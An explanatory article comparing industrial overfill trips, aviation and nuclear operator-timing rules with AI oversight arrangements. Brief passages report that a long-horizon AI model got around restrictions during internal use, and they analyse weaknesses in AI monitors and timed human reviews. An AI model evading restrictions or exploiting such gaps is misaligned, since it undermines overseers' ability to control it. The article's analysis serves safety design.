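# Independent safety triggers and timed human checks, from industrial plant to AI systems

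## What are independent safety triggers and timed human checks?

An independent safety trigger is a sensor or process that can start a protective action without depending on the system it guards. In a timed human check, a person has a fixed period to decide whether an alarm is real and what to do about it. Fuel depots and chemical plants use both, and at least one large AI developer now uses similar arrangements for its models. The vocabulary comes from industrial plant, and most of it can be explained using a single storage tank.

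### A tank being filled

A pipeline delivers petrol into a tank. A gauge measures the level, and a controller closes the inlet valve when the petrol reaches a set height. A separate switch sits higher up, with its own wiring and its own valve on the inlet. If the petrol reaches that switch, the second valve closes, whatever the gauge reads. The trade magazine article *Separating process control and safety systems*, from Control Engineering, uses much the same example.

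The gauge, the controller and the ordinary valve make up the control system, which runs the process in normal operation. In other settings, the control system can be software or an AI model. The high switch and its valve make up the protection system, whose only job is to bring the process to a safe state when it crosses a limit. CEP (2015), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, says the control system keeps the plant running at a profit and the protection system interrupts operation when necessary. The two should share no components, though CEP acknowledges that in real plants they sometimes do.

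When the protection system closes its valve, engineers call the action a trip. A demand is an occasion when a trip is needed. On most nights there is no demand, because the controller stops the filling before the petrol gets near the switch.

A safe state is a condition in which the process can stay without causing the harm in question. For the tank, this is easy to find, because the petrol can sit below the rim for a month with the inlet valve closed. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a model arrangement for a new tank in which the valve fails closed, so that a loss of power also ends in the safe state. But a valve that closes too fast can send a pressure surge back up the pipeline, and HSE expects designers to prevent this. At existing tanks, HSE accepts alternatives to an independent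 automatic trip if the owner can show that the trip would create more serious risks elsewhere.

A false trip is one that happens when there is no danger. HSE does not count it as a failure of the protection system, provided that the system carried out its function, but asks sites to record each one. A false trip still interrupts a delivery, and frequent ones give staff a motive to override the switch, which HSE says they should not do while a tank is filling.

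The opposite error, in which the petrol reaches the switch and nothing happens, is worse. Probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective layer does not work when needed. CEP calculates it by adding the figures for the sensor, the valve and the logic that reads the sensor, since a fault in any of them can leave the tank filling. Suppose the control system lets the level run past its limit once a year, and the owner will accept an overflow once in 5,000 years. The protection system may then fail on no more than one demand in 5,000, a probability of 0.0002. HSE's minimum for large petrol tanks, safety integrity level 1, is far less strict. In CEP's table, it covers probabilities from 0.01 to 0.1, or between one failure in 100 demands and one in 10.

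These figures hold only if the equipment is maintained. A high-level switch may do nothing for years, and a fault in it can stay hidden until a technician tests it or the petrol reaches it. HSE therefore wants regular proof tests that cover, as far as practicable, everything from the sensor at the liquid's surface to the closing valve.

Both systems failed on the same night in December 2005 at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire. According to *Buncefield*, the 2011 account of the causes by the regulators (the Competent Authority), the gauge on Tank 912 stuck at 03:05 while petrol kept flowing in. The gauge system had three alarms at different heights, but none sounded because they all relied on the stuck gauge. The separate switch should have closed the pipeline valves, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The installers apparently thought the padlock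 was an anti-tamper device and left it off, so after a routine test the lever could rest or fall where it disabled the switch. Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 05:37. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour exploded shortly after 06:01, injuring over 40 people but killing no one.

### Three ways to combine a trip with a human check

Designers can put the human check before or after the trip. If the check comes before, either a machine or a person can make the final stop. The person has a fixed time to answer, called the response window. If the window ends without an answer, the system takes its default action, which is an important design choice.

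In a **trip-first** design, the system trips at once, and people work out afterwards whether the danger was real. The high-level switch on the tank works this way. HSE also wants the trip to sound an alarm, so that someone checks that the flow has stopped. It rules out a valve that resets itself, so the delivery stays stopped if nobody comes. Because staff can take their time, this design is the natural choice wherever stopping is safe, though it risks false trips.

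OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted this order for some of its own models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that got around restrictions during internal use. The company paused access and, before restoring it, added a monitor that follows the model's whole course of action. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI calls the first version deliberately conservative and has been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, the equivalent of false trips in industrial plant. One weakness is that the user who reviews the alarm is also the one whose work it interrupted, and so has some reason to let the model continue without a careful check.

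**Trip unless cancelled.** The system raises an alarm, waits for a fixed time and then trips unless a person cancels. Some fire-alarm systems do this, delaying the general alarm while staff look for the fire. An empty control room is not dangerous in itself, because the system still trips, but it will lead to false trips that an attentive person would have prevented. The more serious risks are that a real danger keeps growing during the wait, and that someone cancels a real alarm by mistake.

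One of HSE's worked examples comes close to this arrangement. The tank is 20 metres tall and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, which raises the level by 4 centimetres a minute. An alarm driven by the ordinary gauge sounds at 19.72 metres, and the staff have five minutes to stop the flow. If they do nothing, the petrol reaches the independent switch at 19.92 metres, which sets off the trip. The last 8 centimetres allow two minutes for the flow to stop, including time for someone in the control room to close another valve if the trip fails.

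Here the time limit is how long the rising petrol takes to reach the switch. The staff have no cancel button, so they can prevent the trip only by stopping the flow themselves. That makes the tank safer than a system in which a person can dismiss the alarm, because the switch still works if an operator wrongly decides that the gauge is faulty.

In a **run-while-checking** arrangement, the activity continues while people investigate, and they pause it if they cannot clear the alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) contains such a rule. When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

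Doubt is therefore a reason to pause the activity, but the rule leaves the pause to the people who receive the page. OpenAI describes no automatic pause if nobody answers, so the rule as worded would let the activity continue. If a machine paused the activity at the end of the 30 minutes, the arrangement would become "trip unless cancelled", with the opposite default. Letting the activity run during the check minimises needless stops but risks letting a real danger continue unchecked.

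A tank with alarms but no trip shares this weakness. In another of HSE's examples, the level rises by 2.43 metres an hour. The owner has timed its emergency exercises and allows ten minutes for each response, so it sets the two alarms 0.8 and 0.4 metres below the overfill level. If nobody responds to either, the petrol reaches the overfill level about twenty minutes after the first alarm. HSE prefers an automatic trip for large petrol tanks, with good reason, because an overflow can destroy a depot and a false trip only delays a delivery.

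### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It includes a claim about each protective layer, for example that the switch works on 99 demands out of 100, or that someone always answers the alarm within five minutes. The argument fails if those claims are not true of the real site.

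British law required Buncefield's operator to produce a comparable document, called a safety report. A contractor wrote it, and the operator's board never scrutinised it. The Competent Authority found that the report did not reflect what went on at the depot and described some aspects of it as "aspirational". For instance, the report required a formal review whenever the site replaced critical equipment, but the site held none when it replaced the switch on Tank 912 in 2004.

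How much credit a trigger or a human check deserves in such an argument depends on two questions. Both underlie the Competent Authority's conclusion, drawn from Buncefield and an earlier inquiry into the Texas City refinery explosion, that overfill protection should be independent of normal monitoring and that safety should not rest on operators responding to alarms.

An independent safety trigger should fail separately from what it guards. HSE's safety bulletin *Overfill of vapour recovery units* quotes an engineering rule that the control and protection systems should not share a device if one fault in it could both create the need for protection and disable the response, unless an analysis has shown the overall risk to be acceptable. Even separate devices may fail together. Control Engineering describes a hypothetical tank whose capacity someone has reduced without correcting the instruments.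 Both level sensors then have the wrong range, even if they use different technologies and different people calibrated them. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables two or more layers at once. Buncefield's gauge and switch failed for different technical reasons, but the same contractor maintained the gauge and installed the switch, and the same managers failed to notice that neither was reliable.

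The test also applies to people. HSE treats an alarm as a fully independent layer only if its sensor, display, responding operator and the equipment the operator uses are all different from those in the other layers. A second person who checks the first person's work adds little if both are likely to make the same mistake, and the first may take less care knowing that a check will follow.

A human check works only if the person can act in time. HSE divides what the operator has to do into four steps: observing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning a response and carrying it out. The operator must finish all four before the "point of no return". HSE warns that analysts tend to allow too little time because the right response seems obvious to them. A realistic estimate allows for new staff, experienced staff who have never met that particular alarm, and operators who hesitate because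 they might be criticised for a needless shutdown. Even when the operator has enough time, HSE does not let analysts claim a probability of failure on demand below 0.1 for an ordinary alarm and the person who responds to it, unless a formal assessment supports a lower figure.

A long response window is also useless if nobody knows it has started. At Buncefield, the first spill came two hours and 32 minutes after the gauge stuck, about thirty times the five minutes in HSE's example. The supervisors usually filled tanks until an alarm sounded, but every alarm they were waiting for that night depended on the stuck gauge.

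## What makes a trigger independent, and how much protection does it add?

A trigger needs more than its own sensor to be independent. The sensor's signal has to pass through a computer to reach a valve, and people have to power, test and adjust all of this equipment. If the protection system shares any equipment, power supply or staff with the control system, one failure can disable both.

The main rules on sharing come from IEC 61511, an international standard for protection systems in refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces the first edition, from 2003. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has since replaced that edition with a second, which expands some of the rules.

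### From the sensor to the staff

Suppose the owner of the petrol tank uses the ordinary gauge for both the controller and the trip. The trip might still help if the controller broke down, but it would be useless if the gauge stuck, as Buncefield's three alarms were.

Two sensors can also fail together. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, gives the example of two flow sensors with separate connections to the same pipe, where material in the pipe can plug both connections at once. In a 2025 podcast about the standard, he also advises wiring the two sensors to different input cards, because devices on the same card share circuits.

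The next link is the processor that reads the sensors. If the control and protection systems share a processor, a crash can disable both, however many sensors feed that processor. Marszal argues that a backup processor does not solve this, contrary to what some owners believe, because an ordinary control system switches to its backup only when it detects a fault in the main processor. If it misses the fault, the backup never takes over. The two processors also share firmware and the mechanism that switches between them. In a safety controller, the processors continuously do the same work and compare their results. This catches a broken processor but not a mistake in a program that all of them run.

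Sharing the inlet valve is as bad as sharing the gauge. If the valve jams open, the tank overfills, and the trip can't stop it because it sends its command to the same valve. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives sensors and valves as examples of devices that designers often consider sharing.

The risk of sharing a power supply with the controller depends on how the valve fails. If the valve closes when it loses power, a blackout causes a false trip. A valve that needs power to close will stay open during a blackout, when the controller has also lost power. For equipment that needs power to act, IEC 61511 requires a supplementary supply, such as a battery, and monitoring that detects a loss of power or a broken circuit.

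Maintenance can make triggers fail together even when their hardware is separate. A technician who works from one wrong figure can miscalibrate a whole bank of sensors. Staff also bypass trips on purpose, for instance to test them. Marszal points out that a single switch may bypass several devices, so forgetting to switch it back leaves them all disabled.

Engineers can introduce the same weakness by giving two sensors the same wrong range, as in an example from Control Engineering. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, therefore recommends separate teams, documents and procedures for control and protection. IEC 61511 also normally requires a manual control for operators, such as an emergency stop button, that acts on the valve without going through the protection system's processor.

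### What the standard lets a designer claim

IEC 61511 allows the control and protection systems to share components. The 2003 edition requires the control system to be separate and independent enough not to compromise the protection system, and the owner must show that it is. The rules are stricter about how much risk reduction the owner can claim.

For each hazard, analysts list the protective layers and estimate how much each one reduces the risk. A layer that fails on 1 demand in 100 has a risk reduction factor of 100. If the layers are independent, analysts can multiply their factors, so layers with factors of 10 and 100 together reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. Analysts can therefore be tempted to count as many layers as possible.

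An ordinary control system can count as one of them. For example, it might close a valve when a temperature rises too far, in addition to its normal work. But the Bureau of Indian Standards text requires the factor claimed for it to be below 10, and according to Kenexis the second edition allows 10 at most. In effect, the designer must assume that the control system will fail on about one demand in ten. An owner who wants to claim more has to build the control system to the same standard as a protection system. Under the 2003 edition, analysts also cannot assume that the control system in normal operation will have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years.

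These limits are sensible even for modern equipment that seldom breaks down. The control system may itself have caused the danger, and staff change its programs far more often than those of a protection system. A controller that has run well for ten years may also contain a protective function that nobody has tested.

IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the second edition with its first amendment, lists the expanded rules on control systems among its main changes. Marszal, a longtime member of the American committee for the standard, explains them using an industrial furnace that heats liquid inside tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so the protection system trips the furnace by cutting the fuel. Because restarting is slow and expensive, many owners program the control system to turn the flame down to a minimum when the flow drops, and delay the full trip. The control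 system also displays an alarm when the tubes get too hot, so an operator can step in.

The second edition lets no more than two of these, counting the cause of the problem, pass through the same control system. If the cause was a faulty flow controller, the owner can take credit for either the alarm or the minimum flame, but not both. Marszal doubts that the minimum flame would qualify even then, because it usually relies on the same flow sensor as the faulty controller. If the cause was instead the failure of a pump outside the control system, the owner can take credit for both layers, for a combined factor of 100. Marszal says his own calculations support this limit. Two layers that share only a processor can reach a factor of 100, but adding more layers cannot raise it to 1,000, because the processor will fail too often.

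The standard also requires a common-cause assessment of all the layers. Analysts have to consider whether the layers are independent, whether they use different technology, how far apart they are and what could disable several at once. One example in the standard is a deposit that plugs both a relief valve and the protection system's sensors. Analysts may have to repeat the assessment later, because the protection system has often not been designed in detail when they first study the hazards.

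The assessment can be qualitative. Marszal describes software, sold by Kenexis, with boxes to tick if layers are independent and have no common causes of failure. Ticking a box is better than making no assessment, but it doesn't distinguish layers that share one failure in a thousand from layers that share one in five.

### How shared causes change the arithmetic

If two protective layers each fail on 1 demand in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

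The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for shared causes. Beta (β) is the fraction of a layer's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other layer. If each layer fails with probability *p*, then:

chance that both fail ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If β is 10% and *p* is 0.01, shared causes contribute 0.001 and coincidences only 0.000081, so both layers fail together on about 1 demand in 930. Adding the second layer therefore makes the protection about nine times better, compared with a hundred times if the layers were fully independent.

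Even with β at 1%, the two layers fail together on about 1 demand in 5,000. With β at 20%, they fail together on about 1 in 480. An owner who claims 1 in 10,000 is therefore claiming that almost none of the failures have a shared cause, whether in equipment, maintenance or management.

Adding a third layer of the same kind hardly helps. If the same 10% of failures disable all three layers, the chance that every layer fails drops only from 1 in 930 to about 1 in 1,000. With three independent layers, it would be 1 in a million. Making both original layers ten times more reliable would help more, lowering the chance to about 1 in 9,900, but that is still only a tenfold improvement, compared with a hundredfold if the layers were independent. The owner would often do better to find and remove what the layers have in common.

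The model's weak point is the value of beta, and the 10% used here is only an illustration. A single plant sees so few joint failures that analysts can rarely estimate beta from its records, so they have to rely on judgement or on data from elsewhere. The model also assumes that beta stays constant, although a new contractor or a careless modification could change it suddenly.

### Voting among sensors

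Designers can install several sensors and let them vote on whether to trip the process. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either sensor can cause a trip, so the system misses a demand only if both fail, but a false alarm from either one stops the plant. In a two-out-of-two arrangement, both sensors must signal a trip, so a false trip requires two false alarms at once, but one failed sensor is enough to block a necessary trip.

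Two-out-of-three voting is a compromise. If one sensor sticks low, the other two can still cause the trip, and if one reads falsely high, it cannot cause a trip alone. The table compares these arrangements for sensors that each miss 1 demand in 100 and give a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000.

| Sensors needed for a trip | Missed demands, if independent | Missed demands, if 10% of failures are shared | False trips, if independent |
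|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 day in 1,000 |
| One out of two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 930 | 1 day in 500 |
| Two out of two | 1 in 50 | 1 in 53 | 1 day in 1,000,000 |
| Two out of three | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 810 | 1 day in 330,000 |

With independent sensors, a two-out-of-three system misses about three times as many demands as a one-out-of-two system. Once 10% of failures have a shared cause, the gap nearly disappears, so a plant can use two-out-of-three to avoid most false trips while missing few extra demands. However, the figures for false trips understate how often they happen, because false alarms can also share a cause. If 10% of them do, the two-out-of-three system trips falsely on about 1 day in 9,800, or once in 27 years.

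The right choice depends on how disruptive a false trip would be. For a petrol tank, where stopping is safe, one-out-of-two is reasonable. A plant that takes days to restart has more reason to add a third sensor. IEC 61511 requires the specification to state the highest acceptable rate of false trips alongside the required level of protection, so designers have to consider this trade-off early.

Voting among sensors can't detect an error they all share, such as being set to the same wrong range. It also doesn't protect against failures elsewhere in the chain. If the trip depends on one valve that sticks on 1 demand in 100, the whole system will fail at least that often, however many sensors it has.

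### Should control and protection be separate or integrated?

Engineers disagree about how much separation is worth its cost. The 61508 Association describes four arrangements. In an air-gapped design, control and protection have their own processors, networks and engineering workstations, often from different suppliers. An interfaced design adds a simple data link between them. In an integrated design, the processors are separate but share a network and sometimes a workstation. A "common" design runs both functions in the same controller. In 2017, the association found that integrated designs were increasingly widespread and that "common" designs were still rare.

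The association lists several reasons for separating the protection system from the control system, including fewer common-cause failures, easier testing and better security. The most persuasive reason is that staff often alter the control system, and if the protection system runs on the same controller or uses the same workstation, each alteration could accidentally damage a safety function. Passwords and access controls reduce that risk. An intruder who gets into a shared network is also closer to both systems, and the association says cyber risks grow with integration.

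Some suppliers argue that they can build independence into a single product. Duran and Johnson make this case in *Providing independent layers of protection with integrated safety systems*, a paper from ABB, which sells integrated systems. Johnson worked for Dow Chemical, an ABB customer. The two argue that suppliers can achieve independence by using separate development teams, different programming languages and two types of chip that perform the same function in parallel. Using two unrelated systems also carries a risk, because staff have to learn and maintain both.

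The best example in favour of integrating the protection and control systems is plant start-up. A separate protection system may have one fixed trip setting, which is too strict during start-up, so operators bypass it and sometimes forget to restore it. An integrated system can change the limit automatically as the plant warms up. This removes the hazard of a forgotten bypass, but it makes the protection system depend on the control system. If the control system is wrong about which stage the plant has reached, the protection system will use the wrong limit.

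Duran and Johnson also cite HSE figures on why safety systems fail. Inadequate specification accounts for 44% of failures, changes after commissioning for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%. They conclude that human error is the larger problem and that simpler, integrated systems would reduce it. The first conclusion is fair, but the second does not follow. A bad specification will cause trouble in integrated and separate systems alike, and separation is supposed to limit failures that come from later changes.

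The paper cites Dow's experience as evidence that integration works. Dow has run control and protection on the same computers since the mid-1990s, in hundreds of installations. But the paper gives no count of missed demands and no comparison with separate systems, so while it shows that a large company can operate this way, it doesn't establish whether doing so is as safe as keeping them separate.

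The case for integration is stronger for shared sensors. In one Dow oven, the fuel controller and the high-temperature trip both read the same two temperature sensors. The conventional design would give each system its own sensor, so if the controller's sensor stuck low, the oven would overheat and safety would depend on the one remaining sensor. If both systems instead act on the higher of the two readings, a single stuck sensor neither causes the overheating nor blocks the trip. A cause that disables both sensors would defeat either design, and Dow acknowledges this risk and allows for it when deciding how often to test.

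Control Engineering reports that most companies and experts accept shared sensors after proper analysis. It recommends wiring each sensor to the protection system first and passing the reading on to the control system, which should take the safe action if the reading stops arriving. Shared processors are more controversial, and the extra caution is justified because engineers can list most of the ways a temperature sensor fails but can't do the same for a large program.

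### Buncefield

Tank 912's design had the separation that IEC 61511 requires, with a gauge and a high-level switch that worked on different principles. The Competent Authority found that daily practice at the depot was very different.

The gauge stuck 14 times, about once a week, between 31 August 2005, when the tank returned to service after maintenance, and the explosion on 11 December. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. Other times they called the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never properly identified the cause. The supervisors did not log the faults consistently, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

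A stuck gauge was dangerous only if the tank was filling and nobody noticed, so most of these faults did not require the switch to act. But they made the depot depend on the switch far more than would be expected from the design.

People at the depot had already been paying little attention to its switches. By the first week of April 2004, they knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank and did not replace the switch until 1 July. They also used Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, without a switch for at least nine months.

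The new switch had a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and lowering it disabled the switch. Tank 912 did not need the lower position, which was useful only where the device had to detect a low level. Without its padlock, the lever could end up in that position after a test, leaving the switch disabled. IEC 61511 includes a note that designers should minimise the dangerous failures that test equipment can cause. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping.

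According to the Competent Authority, the unreliable gauge and the disabled switch each made the depot more dependent on the other device. One supervisor had asked for a backup switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. An analyst who studied only the equipment might have called the gauge and the switch independent.

The supervisors also had little else to check the gauge against. Another site controlled the pipeline that fed Tank 912, and the supervisors could not see the pipeline's flow rate. Later versions of the gauging system could warn staff when a tank's level did not match the filling data, but the depot had not upgraded. The control screen had an emergency stop button for the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this.

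Auditors had checked whether the depot's safety systems were in place, but not whether staff used them or whether they were effective. Drawings can show that a gauge and a switch are separate, but only fault logs and test results can show that both work. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* records that the official inquiry later recommended a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling and a systematic method for deciding how reliable it must be.

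### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Buncefield depot failed to maintain a design that was sound in outline, whereas the Boeing 737 MAX had a flaw in the design itself. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the nose and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically adjusted the trim to lower the nose but relied on only one of the two sensors.

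On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators found that a replacement sensor on the aircraft had not been calibrated properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Flight data described by Fortune (2018) showed the captain's sensor reading more than 20 degrees higher than the other one. The MCAS software apparently responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down. The pilots repeatedly trimmed it back up, but the software kept pushing it down, and the trim moved more than 30 times during the flight.

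Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, published the official account, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). In a passage quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), the committee lists reliance on a single sensor as one of nine contributing factors. Bellamy (2019) notes that the committee also criticised pilot training, the reporting of earlier faults and the oversight of the aircraft's certification.

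The same weakness contributed to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. A false reading from the left sensor set off four successive nose-down movements during the six-minute flight, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The two crashes killed 346 people (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

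MCAS's nose-down command worked much like a trip driven by one sensor, although MCAS was not a separate protection system like the switch on the tank. Both aircraft crashed after what amounted to a series of false trips. A false trip on a petrol tank leaves the petrol below the rim, but an aircraft that has just taken off has no comparable safe state, so the design needed strong protection against false commands. The second sensor could have provided that protection if MCAS had acted only when both sensors agreed.

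The design relied on the pilots as the safeguard against a false command, but the faulty sensor affected them too. On the Lion Air flight, it set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The captain was therefore receiving a false stall warning while the software pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* reports that Boeing had also failed to install an alert that could have warned the crew. HSE's test for alarms requires a separate sensor, so by that test the captain was not a fully independent check.

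Before the aircraft returned to service, the US regulator required MCAS to read both sensors, according to World of Aviation. Two readings can show that one sensor is wrong, but not which one. If the software stays off whenever the readings disagree, the pilots lose its help each time a sensor fails, but that is much less dangerous than software that repeatedly forces the nose down.

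## How long should operators have before safety depends on them?

HSE's worked examples give fuel depot staff five or ten minutes to respond to a high-level alarm. Nuclear regulators in Europe expect designers to keep a reactor safe for about 30 minutes after a fault without any help from its operators. That figure is a minimum, whereas the 30 minutes in OpenAI's rule on security alerts is a maximum for the staff who investigate.

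### The 30-minute rule

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains the rule in its guidance for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). If a fault could become dangerous in less than about 30 minutes, the protection system should start automatically and work without human help. It should also have enough capacity to keep going, such as enough cooling water that nobody has to start anything by hand early in the accident.

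The rule still lets operators start a protection system before it starts itself, and step in at once to restore it if it fails. But they should not be able to switch off or weaken a system that is working properly while the signal that set it off is still present. On the petrol tank, staff could close the inlet valve early but could not reopen it while petrol was touching the high switch. Owners sometimes want operators to act early for commercial reasons, and ONR accepts this if the owner shows that the action cannot defeat a working protection system.

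The ban on cancelling a trip suits plant that has a safe state. It covers only correct trips, but a broken sensor can also produce a persistent signal, as it did on the 737 MAX. A false trip at a reactor stops the chain reaction and the owner loses some electricity output, so making operators wait risks much less there than on an aircraft.

ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure is "not based on a systematic analysis" of how long operators need to prepare a response. The result of such an analysis would vary with the fault, the plant's design and the support its operators had. ONR keeps the figure because operators are most likely to make a mistake just after a fault begins, when they may be under stress and facing many alarms, without yet understanding what has happened. The risk of error falls as they get time to think.

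The fixed period also makes designers provide large enough automatic systems from the start. That matters because nobody can time the operators before the plant exists, and adding a bigger water tank afterwards is expensive.

The rule covers design-basis faults, which are the accidents a plant's design has to withstand. When analysts calculate the overall probability of an accident, ONR lets them use their best estimate of how fast operators will act. It also exempts actions to limit a severe accident beyond the design basis. Operators may have to act early in such an accident, but ONR tells inspectors to treat claims that they will succeed with considerable caution. The operators' only experience of these events comes from emergency exercises and perhaps some sessions on simulators that model them poorly.

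### When the clock starts

Some regulators agree on 30 minutes but count from different moments. ONR quotes the reference levels for existing reactors published by the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) and compares them with its own principles. WENRA counts from the initiating event, such as a pipe break, while ONR counts from when the plant indicates to the operator that the protection system is needed.

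The first alarm often sounds soon after a fault begins, but it can come much later if the fault is hidden. Suppose a leak begins at minute 0 and the first alarm sounds at minute 10. WENRA's period ends at minute 30, when the operators have known about the leak for only 20 minutes, and ONR's ends at minute 40. If the operators then need ten minutes to line up a pump, they finish at minute 40 under WENRA's period and minute 50 under ONR's. If they have to finish by minute 45, their plan passes only under WENRA's.

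ONR's clock measures thinking time better than WENRA's, although WENRA partly makes up for this by separately requiring that control-room staff have enough time to understand the situation. But ONR's clock starts only if something alerts the operator, and at Buncefield nothing did before the petrol spilled. The safety case must therefore account separately for the time the equipment takes to detect a fault, and ONR requires it to state that time.

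WENRA allows operator actions within the first 30 minutes if the owner justifies them and supports them with clear written procedures, and if the staff practise them regularly on a full-scale simulator.

Actions outside the control room take longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives example minimum times of 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 minutes for actions in the field. ONR has no 60-minute rule and warns that 60 minutes may be too short even on a realistic estimate. It wants analysts to add up the whole sequence, starting with at least 30 minutes for the control room to detect and diagnose the fault. If the control room then needs 5 minutes to brief a field operator, who takes 15 minutes to reach a valve and 20 to open it, the job takes 70 minutes from the first alarm.

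### From T0 to T4

ONR describes the timing of a manual action as a series of points from T0 to T4. The table adds times for an invented fault in which operators must start a cooling system by hand.

| Point | What happens | Minute |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The plant needs the safety system | 0 |
| T1 | An alarm tells the operators | 1 |
| Tp | The operators have diagnosed the fault and are ready to act | 13 |
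| T2 | The safety case can start to count on their action | 31 |
| Tc | The operators have completed the action | 41 |
| T3 | Last moment at which the safety system can start and still make the plant safe | 50 |
| T4 | The plant is in its safe state | 65 |

The operators are ready at minute 13, but their action cannot count in the safety case until minute 31, 30 minutes after the alarm. If they needed longer than 30 minutes to get ready, T2 would be later to match. The action takes ten minutes, so in the safety case they finish at minute 41. The plan passes because this is before the last safe moment.

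It passes with plenty of room. The operators are ready 18 minutes before the earliest credited action, and the action ends 9 minutes before the last safe moment. In practice, they would probably finish at about minute 23. Diagnosis could take 26 minutes longer than expected and they would still finish in time, at minute 49.

Now suppose the fault develops faster, and the last safe moment is minute 25. By the estimate, the operators still finish at minute 23, two minutes before the deadline. But they miss it if the diagnosis takes three minutes longer than expected, which could easily happen if they finish another task first or misread one alarm. Under the 30-minute rule, the designer has to assume in the safety case that they finish at minute 41, 16 minutes too late, and so must make the cooling system start automatically. If it fails to start, the operators can still start it themselves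 at minute 13, but the plant's safety no longer depends on their doing so.

A designer could instead slow the fault, for instance by fitting a larger tank so that the water lasts beyond minute 41. The owner of an existing plant may ask ONR to accept an earlier manual action, but must then show why automation is not reasonably practicable and that the operators have time to spare. ONR also expects obvious alarms, simple actions, regular training, and feedback that shows the operators whether the action worked.

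The whole timeline depends on the estimate that operators will be ready by minute 13. Analysts make such estimates by breaking the job into tasks, running simulations or watching people do the work. ONR wants the estimate to be cautious and to include time for operators to finish what they were doing and make sense of the alarms. It also encourages analysts to test whether a foreseeable delay would push the plan over a "cliff edge", as the three-minute delay does here.

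The 30 minutes cover the operators' first attempt to understand the event. This period does not restart when new information arrives, but the owner must still show there is enough time for each later task.

### The American assessment

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered setting its own time criterion but decided against it. According to NRC's *Item B-17*, the agency identified the question in 1978, when American plants relied on operators to respond to certain disturbances. At some plants, for example, the emergency cooling system first drew water from a storage tank. Before the tank ran dry, operators had to switch the system by hand to recirculate water that had already passed through the reactor.

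In March 1982, NRC staff estimated what the country would gain by automating more of these actions. They assumed automatic controls would fail on about 1 demand in 10,000, and trained operators on about 1 in 100 in the stressful early period and 1 in 1,000 later on. On these assumptions, replacing an operator with an automatic control would prevent 99% of the failures in the early period and 90% of the later ones.

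These rates were assumptions, and the early one was generous to operators. HSE's usual limit for an alarm and the person who answers it is 1 in 10, which is ten times worse. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because HSE's includes the alarm equipment and covers fuel depot staff as well as highly trained reactor crews. Even so, an owner could make a manual action look adequate or inadequate just by choosing between them.

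The staff also assumed that operator error caused 40% of the total risk from the plants. They estimated that automation would spare the public 7,800 man-rem of radiation (the dose summed over everyone exposed) and cost $72 million for 143 plants, or about $9,200 per man-rem. NRC gave the issue medium priority.

NRC may have underestimated the benefit of automation. It assumed that operators took 10% of the early actions and half of the later ones, and that new criteria would automate half of those early actions and a fifth of the later ones. The published benefit matches a calculation that multiplies the risk from operator error by both sets of percentages. But that risk already excludes the actions that machines take, so multiplying it by the operators' share of actions appears to exclude them twice. Without that step, automation would avert about 38,000 man-rem, nearly five times the published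 figure.

NRC staff warned that a more rigorous analysis could raise or lower the result by a factor of 10 to 100, so even a fivefold change is within the estimate's uncertainty. The estimate could justify more research, but it was too uncertain to settle whether to automate.

The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements. It concluded that other changes since 1978, including better training, simulators that matched particular plants and a study of accident risks at every operating plant, had dealt with the concern. Plants had also adopted symptom-based emergency procedures, which tell operators how to respond to instrument readings without first working out the cause.

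Those procedures address part of the problem well because they shorten the diagnosis that the 30-minute rule is meant to allow for. They do not help an operator who has too little time to carry out the response. NRC's account of the closure includes no measured error rates, so it is unclear how much the changes improved on the 1982 assumptions.

### From fixed margins to calculated times

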